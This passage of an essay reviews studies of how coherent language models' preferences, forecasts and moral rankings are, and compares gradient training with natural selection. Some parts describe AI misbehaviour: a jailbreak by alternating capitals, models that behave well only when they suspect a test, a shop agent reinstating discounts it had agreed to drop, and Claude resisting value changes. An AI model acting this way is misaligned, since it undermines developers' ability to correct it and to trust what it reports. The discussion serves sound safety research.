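where *μ* is the expected return in per cent, *σ* is the standard deviation of the return, and a higher *β* means a stronger dislike of risk. Their estimate of *β* was 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) and 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Suppose that one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. Qwen's utilities are 5.6 and 8.8, so it should take the riskier portfolio. Ministral's are 4.4 and 0.1, so it should take the safer one. Someone who lets a model invest for them may get a perfectly coherent attitude to risk that isn't their own.

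### Details that shouldn't matter

Buchanan and Foster also offered each model two identical portfolios, labelled A and B. A model with no preference between the labels should pick each half the time, but nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means an even split. This bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, and they cancelled its effect on the other tests by asking each question in both orders. A user who asks only once gets no such correction, so the order may determine which one the model picks when two portfolios are almost equally good.

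Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the others also changed the odds between the original two. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B). This decoy mainly changed how strongly the models preferred one portfolio and rarely which one they preferred, whereas most of the túngara frogs switched from one call to the other when a decoy was added. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as, say, an economist or a biotechnology expert made its budget choices much less consistent.

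Moral choices seem to be less stable than financial ones. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini and Grok, pairs of short stories in which someone breaks a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which was worse. The stories covered seven principles. Each model made one set of choices for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders, which gave 12 sets per model and 60 in all. The models answered without reasoning first.

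In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 21 pairs of principles would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets. Only 13 sets fitted Regenwetter's alternative, in which someone switches between several transitive rankings.

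The rankings also depended on which story came first. Swapping the order changed the ranking, or the violations of it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from most serious to second least serious. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, but its results stayed the same in only three of six comparisons.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, most of this inconsistency disappeared. Four of the five models now had a transitive ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, and the four rankings were nearly identical. The following example shows how averaging can produce a ranking that was absent from the separate answers.

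| | Chose A over B | Chose B over C | Chose A over C | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 90% | 40% | Circle |
| Reverse order | 40% | 40% | 90% | Circle |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A, then B, then C |

The reverse happened on Bales's company board, where consistent members produced a circular vote. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders because this helps show what a model favours apart from the effect of order. But averaging exaggerates how consistent the model will seem to a user who asks one question in one order.

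The averaged rankings also resemble human ones, since most people in an earlier study by Regenwetter's group put physical harm first and disloyalty last. The group found that people's moral judgements were transitive, which suggests that people are more coherent than the models. However, researchers have to pool a person's repeated answers to estimate how often they choose each option, and pooling may also make people look more coherent than they are.

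### Two ways to ask for a price

Preference reversal, the conflict between people's choices and the prices they put on things, has a close parallel in language models. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a user's tastes to a model and asked it about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked the most the user would pay for each item, and what change in one offer's price would make the user like it exactly as much as another.

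Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $300 for room X, which costs $200, and up to $400 for room Y, which costs $250. Room X is then worth $100 more to the user than its price, and room Y $150 more, so Y's price could rise by $50 before the user stopped preferring it. If the model also estimates that Y would have to be $20 cheaper for the user to prefer it, its estimates are inconsistent. A booking program would reserve Y if it used the first estimates and X if it used the second.

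Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation wouldn't count as inconsistency. None of the six models gave answers that a single set of dollar values could explain.

| Model | Comparisons where the two methods disagreed | Comparisons where they favoured opposite offers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
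| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The best-fitting dollar values typically missed the models' average answers by 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Qwen had the fewest clear disagreements but the worst fit on hotels. Its answers may have varied so much between attempts that the test often couldn't distinguish a contradiction from noise.

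The test assumes that a dollar matters equally to the user whatever they buy, which is reasonable for a flight but less so for a year's rent. It also measures the models' guesses about someone else's tastes, which could be inconsistent even if a model's own choices were not. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so we don't know whether people would do better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since released stronger models than those in the table.

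### Betting against a model's forecasts

Incoherent probabilities expose a forecaster to a Dutch book, a set of bets on which they lose money whatever happens. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning from 15 language models. They gave each model a stock's recent returns and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges.

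In one example, a model put the chance of a return slightly below zero at 40.00%, the chance of one slightly above zero at 38.33%, and the chance of one in either range at 81.67%. The third figure should be the sum of the first two, 78.33%. If each ticket pays $1 when the return falls in its range, a gambler can buy tickets on the two narrow ranges from the model for 78.33 cents and sell it a ticket on the wide range for 81.67 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the gambler keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per dollar of the three tickets' combined face value.

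The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar with GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 cents with Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. This fits de Finetti's theorem, which suggests that a process rewarding accuracy pushes towards coherence, but weakly.

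A model's coherence also depended on the prompt. Showing GPT-OSS-120B how often the stock's past returns had landed in each range made its forecasts more coherent. Giving it a news headline about the company, or instructions on how to forecast, made them less coherent. Adding irrelevant details could increase the gambler's profit tenfold. Questions that linked two stocks or several days produced more contradictions than questions about one stock on one day.

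No one was actually betting against these forecasts. Andrews also cites Chadwick and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that a trader can run money pumps on models with circular preferences. As with supermarket shoppers, the models lose money only if someone takes the trouble to exploit them. That may be easier with a language model, because a trader can question it thousands of times to find contradictions before offering any bets.

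### What reasoning changes

Several of these tests made the models answer immediately. Many newer models can write out a chain of reasoning first, and this seems to make them more coherent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models from several families on the four axioms of expected utility theory. The models that reasoned first satisfied the axioms more often, while models that answered without reasoning often failed basic requirements.

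With reasoning on, a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose between gambles almost entirely by expected value. Such a model would take a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a certain $5. It showed little of the human tendency to misjudge probabilities or to weigh losses more heavily than gains. But it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, as ambiguity-averse people do. The models also showed the reverse of the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to value things more once they own them.

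Emotional prompts had a large effect on the reasoning model's choices. When Tak and colleagues told it to feel mild fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds were. When they told it to feel angry, it took more gambles, including ones that were worth less on average than the guaranteed money. Yet its compliance with the axioms fell only slightly. Its choices were fairly consistent under any one emotional prompt, even though someone could change them by changing the prompt.

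Reasoning also helps models revise their beliefs. Suppose that a sample is equally likely to contain either of two proteins, and a test comes out positive 80% of the time for the first and 20% for the second. One positive result should raise the probability of the first protein to 80%, and a second to 94%. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on problems like this, using fictional proteins so that the models couldn't rely on facts they had learned. The models generally broke Bayes' rule without reasoning, but modern ones that reasoned calculated the exact answer and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they came close to the right answer even on problems with no exact formula.

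These results fit Lieder and Griffiths's view that human biases shrink when thinking takes less effort. But reasoning doesn't remove every contradiction. Andrews notes that Paleka and colleagues found substantial inconsistency in 2025 even in the forecasts of models that reasoned at length. GPT-OSS-120B, which also reasons before answering, still gave forecasts in separate conversations that a gambler could exploit. Reasoning lets a model check its arithmetic within one conversation, but it doesn't let the model compare its answers with those it gave in another.

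### Preferences that don't affect effort

A consistent ranking matters more for safety if it guides what a model does outside the questionnaire. After fitting their seven models' utilities, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether it does. They asked each model to write an essay, a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome was sometimes near the top of the model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Other language models then compared a piece written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome and judged which was better, without knowing which was which.

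The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The models could have done better work. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, their work won 76.8% of the time and clearly improved in 25 of the 28 combinations. When the prompt called the model "world-class" rather than "skilled", its work won 61.2% of the time. The models also responded to what the sponsor would pay for. When that was something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work written with no sponsor.

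Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences between outcomes are not evidence that a model is motivated to bring them about. But the result could also have arisen because the models treated the sponsor as fictional, or because the prize was too remote from the writing. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but did not reliably predict how well they did a task. These findings support Ngo's doubt about whether anyone knows what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer. A utility function that predicts 94% of a model's answers may describe only how it answers one kind of question.

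### Errors that change from run to run

Anthropic's fellows programme produced a different measure of incoherence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

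Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one. Run-to-run variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose three models write a program many times, and two automatic tests check each version. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the ideal result is always 1.

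| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails one test, always passes the other | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Fails each test half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Fails each test one time in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

The first two models fail equally often, but the first always makes the same mistake. The third programs far better than the other two, and variance makes up the largest share of its error. If a model passes a single test with probability *m*, its error is 1 − *m* and its variance is *m*(1 − *m*), so the share of its error that comes from variance is *m*.

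In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The share of the models' error that came from variance rose with the length of their reasoning or the number of actions they took. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same task. Attempts with more reasoning or more actions were about as successful as the others, but more of their error came from variance. On the programming tasks, this means that the longer attempts failed different tests from one attempt to the next, whereas the shorter ones tended to fail the same tests.

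Model size had a less consistent effect. As the Qwen3 models got larger, the share of error from variance fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

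Averaging several answers to the same question divided the variance by the number of answers. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.9, averaging nine answers cuts the variance to 0.1, and its share of the error falls from 90% to 50%. An AI system acting in the world can rarely do this, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They made an exception for goals that developers specify badly, since a model could learn such a goal and pursue it consistently.

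### Whether variance is incoherence

The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that this measure has little to do with whether an AI system pursues coherent goals. A very powerful system might almost never fail, and then only at random. Nearly all of its error would come from variance, as with the third programmer in the table, but it could still be dangerous if its aims were bad. The post adds that in most of the experiments, the larger models' errors were as random as the smaller models' or less random.

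Another commenter pointed out that random behaviour can be the best policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, which would register as extreme incoherence on this measure. One of the researchers agreed in the discussion that the word "incoherence" had misled readers, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post to clarify that they had measured the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes.

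Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author who proposed the "hot mess" theory in 2023, apologized for the sloppy wording of the original post but defended the paper. He argued that if a model's errors come mostly from variance, any goal it pursues against its training will probably differ from one run to the next, which would be much safer than a consistent goal. An AI system secretly pursuing its own goal would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. He also argued that AI companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but put no real pressure on how that error divides between bias and variance, so we should not expect the remaining errors to become consistent just because they become rarer.

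His argument about secret goals works only if the system acts on its goal during the tests. If it behaved well whenever it suspected a test, the measurements would show only its ordinary mistakes. Hägele and colleagues also had to use tasks with a known correct result, and performance on those tasks is weak evidence of what a model would do with an open-ended goal.

The measure also differs from coherence in the sense of expected utility theory. A model that made the same cyclic choices on every run would have no variance, yet a money pump could easily exploit it. Another model might have stable, fully coherent preferences but often slip in carrying them out, like most of Birnbaum's subjects, so its errors would vary from run to run.

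## How gradient training and deployment differ from natural selection

Language models contradict themselves in some of the same ways as people, but the process that produces the models is very different. Gradient training adjusts a network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, in small steps to reduce a measured error or raise a reward. If gradient training can remove incoherence that natural selection left in place, the survival of human incoherence is a poor guide to future AI systems.

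### Scoring lives and scoring answers

Natural selection in effect scores an animal once, by the number of surviving offspring it leaves. That number depends on thousands of meals, escapes and courtships, but doesn't show which ones went badly.

Training scores each answer separately. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to forecast news events. The model made five passes through about 54,000 questions and answered each question eight times per pass, for a total of about 2.2 million scored answers. The run took about five days on eight graphics processors.

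The scores also helped determine how to change the model. The training method compares the eight answers to a question. If two are right and earn one point each, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The method then calculates which direction to move each of the eight billion weights to make the better answers more likely, and moves them all slightly. Natural selection, by contrast, depends on helpful mutations arising by chance. Even in training, though, the model gets only one score for an answer that may contain thousands of words of reasoning, and a lucky guess gets the same score as a good argument.

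Natural selection changes genes, which affect decisions only indirectly, by building the brain that makes them. Training changes the weights that produce a network's answers, so a correction acts directly on the behaviour that scored badly. The learning people do during their lives is a closer parallel to training, but children don't inherit what their parents learned, whereas every copy of a network starts with everything the network learned in training.

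Corrections also take far fewer steps in training than in natural selection. Selection takes nearly 20,000 generations to spread a variant with a 0.1% advantage, whereas Chandak's final run took about 1,300 updates to the weights. However, the same weights produce every answer, so fixing one habit may disturb another.

### Why a small loss can move weights

Chance usually wipes out a new gene variant with only a small advantage, but a neural network's weights can't be lost this way. If moving a weight slightly in one direction improves the average score, training will tend to move it that way, however small the improvement.

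Suppose it rains on 60% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain. In a simplified version of training, each step adjusts the two forecasts directly to reduce their squared errors. With a suitable step size, a rainy day raises the rain forecast by 3 percentage points and a dry day lowers it by 7, so the average change is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 7 = −1 point. The no-rain forecast also falls by 1 point on average. The forecasts initially add up to 120%, and the excess over 100% shrinks by about a tenth per step, to about 2 points after 22 steps, even though training rewards only the accuracy of each forecast and not whether they add up to 100%.

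The rain forecast moves the wrong way on most days, because most days are rainy and each rainy day pushes it up. But a consistent push adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. A consistent push one-hundredth the size of a typical random one therefore dominates after about 10,000 steps. In a run of 1,300 steps, it would have to be about one thirty-sixth the size, so training also has a threshold that a consistent push must exceed to dominate. Developers can lower that threshold by training for longer.

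None of this helps with behaviour that training never scores. If nobody asks the forecaster about dry days, nothing corrects the 50%.

### Training that raised consistency

Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model for correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not for consistency. They then tested its consistency with ten checks that Daniel Paleka and colleagues had introduced in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). One check requires that the chance of two events both happening be no higher than the chance of either one alone. The main measure, arbitrage, is how much an adversary is guaranteed to gain by exploiting the contradictions.

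Chandak and colleagues report a 44% improvement in arbitrage in their main text, but their detailed results show a fall of only 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. Contradictions about two events both happening fell by 75%, while those between an event and its opposite rose by 46%, perhaps because only about 2,000 of the training questions had yes-or-no answers. So training for accuracy modestly and unevenly improved the model's overall coherence, as one would expect from de Finetti's theorem.

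The choice of reward also mattered. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded the model only for well-judged confidence, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, which was coherent but useless. Adding a reward for correct answers cut such answers to about 4%.

Another approach is to train a model to imitate a consistent reasoner. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this with a task in which, over five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user wanted. The user's preferences about things such as price and stops stay the same, but the model isn't told them. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, compared two of the resulting models, one trained on the users' actual choices and the other on the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule.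 The model trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program in 84% of new cases, and the one trained on users' choices in 69%. A model with neither kind of training did little better than chance (33%).

The model learned more from the program's guesses than from the right answers because nobody can know what the user wants in the first round. Training on the right answer therefore rewards lucky guesses, while the program's recommendation shows what the evidence supports. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found estimates of the user's preferences encoded inside the trained models. When they transferred these estimates from the model trained on the program's guesses to the one trained on the right answers, the second model's recommendations came closer to Bayes' rule, though not as close as the first model's. Training had therefore changed the model's internal estimates as well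 as its final answers.

Developers can also reward consistency itself. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to read groups of related forecasts by GPT-5.1, along with the reasoning behind each, and revise them. The original forecasts might, for example, give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%. Training penalized inaccuracy, contradictions and large departures from the original forecasts.

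| Method | Change in forecast error | Change in failures to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained second model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten attempts by GPT-5.1 | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model with no special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every contradiction but improved accuracy little or made it worse. Forecasts of 70% and 50% that should add up to 100% can be changed to 60% and 40% or to 50% and 50%, and only the evidence shows which is better. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their second model, its gain in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* had similarly reported that adjusting forecasts to pass one check did not reliably improve their accuracy or their results on other checks.

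### Andrews's proposal

Andrews suggests a more systematic penalty. Developers would invent choice problems, collect a model's answers, and penalize it in training for violating the axioms. For probabilities, the penalty would be the profit a gambler could guarantee per dollar of bets. A gambler can sell the forecaster with 70% and 50% a $1 ticket on rain and a $1 ticket on no rain for $1.20 in total, and pay out $1 whatever the weather. The profit is 20 cents on $2 of tickets, so the penalty is 0.10.

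This penalty resembles Chu and Chu's money pump, which quickly taught people to stop reversing their preferences. But developers could apply it to millions of invented problems, without waiting to see whether the forecasts come true. The pressure also stays constant as the contradiction shrinks. Lowering either forecast by one point cuts the penalty by 0.005 whether the two add up to 120% or 101%, whereas the pressure from rewarding accuracy weakens as the forecasts approach the truth. Andrews also proposes describing each problem in several ways and penalizing any difference between the answers, which would train directly against framing effects.

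Andrews stresses that coherence is not enough. A forecaster who always gives 50% to an event and 50% to its opposite incurs no penalty, and a model with terrible aims could satisfy every axiom. Developers would also have to choose which axioms to enforce, since strict expected utility theory forbids extra caution about unknown odds, which some people may want in an AI system. Andrews reports no training experiment. Yuan's results suggest that Andrews's penalty could work, but only if developers combined it with a reward for accuracy.

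### Deployment compared with a human life

Once a model is in use, an inconsistency can do more harm than it would in a person, because every copy of the model shares it. Even the most coherent model that Andrews and Sarkar tested would lose about $2,000 over a million one-dollar bets against a gambler who exploited its forecasts.

An adversary can also try again from the same starting point. A shopkeeper who turns down a strange offer will be on guard when the same customer comes back, but a model that begins each conversation afresh has no record of the earlier attempt. If a trick works one time in a hundred, someone who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

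Developers can correct all copies of a model with one update. Each new day trader in Taiwan had to learn from their own losses, but a model's successors don't have to learn from their own mistakes if the correction covers enough cases. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* describes one that didn't. ChatGPT refused to explain how to make methamphetamine, but for a while it would explain it to anyone who typed the question in alternating capitals.

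A model could also check itself for contradictions more thoroughly than a person can. Supermarket shoppers don't have the prices they would need to find their own contradictions. An AI system with access to its records could answer the same question in a hundred wordings and compare its answers, much as Yuan's second model compares related forecasts. But in most current systems the weights stay fixed during use, so the model can act on what it finds only through notes, new instructions or later training.

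Grace points out that owners have reason to correct a system even if it is consistent by its own standards. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together you have wasted money. The AI may like red balls more on Tuesdays, but you will still want to change it.

### A shop that customers could talk into losses

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message. Employees soon talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15.

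Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. Suppose a drink costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3.00. At full price, 100 sales earn a $60 profit. With the discount, the price falls to $2.25, so the shop loses 15 cents on each of the 99 sales to employees and makes 60 cents on the other, for a total loss of $14.25. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced it would drop the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

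Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, take payment before ordering, and compare suppliers' prices on the web. Its instructions also required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The chains in the section on firms missed profits that their accounts didn't record, whereas here a record of each item's cost made losses visible.

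Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive and required its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so Anthropic thinks the shop may have begun to make money in spite of the chief executive.

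The shop's agents remained easy to fool. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. A staff member convinced Claudius, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had won the job.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions in the same period, and employees were getting tired of asking for discounts, so nobody can tell how much each change helped. The company had not trained either version to run a shop. It suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them too eager to please customers. If so, the discounts customers obtained are better evidence of a conflict between two aims than of poor arithmetic. The discount codes that came back within days are harder to explain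 that way.

### What training leaves alone

Developers mostly reward success at tasks and user satisfaction, so training puts little pressure on an inconsistency that affects neither, however precise the method is. Most rewards also apply to a single conversation or task, so a contradiction between answers given in separate ones may never affect a score.

The first stage of training can even reward incoherence, because a language model starts by learning to predict text that people wrote. To predict the students' answers to the disease problem, a model would have to favour the safe programme when its description mentioned lives saved and reject it when the description mentioned deaths. Models that reason before answering do better, which suggests that later training can remove the habit, but that training has to work against what the model has already learned.

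Training also covers a limited range of situations, and a system may be coherent only within that range. If the range is wide enough, though, the system may learn to maximize expected utility as a general method and keep doing so in unfamiliar situations, with aims that nobody predicted.

Designers may prefer some incoherence. Eric Drexler has suggested keeping AI systems safe by optimizing them to use few computing resources, and removing a contradiction may take more computation than the improvement justifies. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and a developer who stopped limiting its use would gain an advantage over those who didn't. Peter Eckersley proposed that an AI unsure which moral theory is right might pick one at random for each decision. Such a system would be inconsistent by design, but it might not stay that way, because the parts that represent different theories could gain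 by agreeing on a compromise, which the designers might not like.

The speed of training therefore doesn't settle how coherent AI systems will become. Grace makes a related point about the slowness of evolution, that the strength of the pressure depends on how hard it is for an agent to reform, which in turn depends on its means of changing itself. Humans have little ability to rewrite their own preferences, so we can't tell from human behavior what an agent with more of that ability would do.

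### Whether evolution is a good analogy

Researchers also disagree about whether evolution shows what kind of goals training will produce. Astral Codex Ten argues that it does. Evolution selected people for reproductive success over a huge number of generations, and they ended up wanting things that used to go with it, such as sex, status and food, along with oddities like coin collections. By this argument, an AI trained to do office work should also end up with a scattered set of aims, only some of which match what its developers wanted. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, adds that humans did not start pursuing genetic fitness once they were clever enough to understand it, and invented condoms instead.

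*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* replies that evolution succeeded by its own standard. If that standard is the number of copies of our genes, humans have outdone a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. Critics in the comments answer that selection doesn't favour large totals. A gene that gives its carriers 10% more offspring than their neighbours will spread even if it cuts everybody's offspring by 30% once the whole population has it. The population will then have 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 times as many offspring as before. The critics are right about how selection works, and people who deliberately have fewer children than they could are not maximizing their share of the next generation.

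Evolution may never have had a single target. When soot darkened English cities, selection favoured dark moths, and when the air cleared it favoured pale ones. Developers, by contrast, can reward the same thing throughout training. People still want most of what selection favoured in their ancestors, including children, and they limited family size long before modern contraception. On this view, humans have largely kept the traits that selection gave them, and an AI might likewise keep the traits that training gives it.

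The philosopher Joe Carlsmith emphasizes another difference. Evolution couldn't have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean from human text, before developers start rewarding them for either. Understanding a concept doesn't make a system care about it, but training can build on that understanding. Carlsmith also thinks critics are inconsistent when they count a model's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easier.

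He accepts that the motives of AI systems may be strange. But he thinks a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can be safe with imperfect motives, just as a program can classify photographs of cats reliably without processing them as people do. An AI with the power to shape the whole future as it saw fit would need motives much closer to perfect. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain a system smarter than humans.

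Developers can reward deference as directly as they reward accuracy, but a model that understands its training could defer only when it expects to be scored. Evolution has no parallel to this problem, because an animal can't find out which traits selection favours and pretend to have them. Astral Codex Ten discusses an experiment in which Claude resisted an attempt to give it worse values, and concludes that developers can't count on correcting a model's flaws one by one if the model is hiding them.
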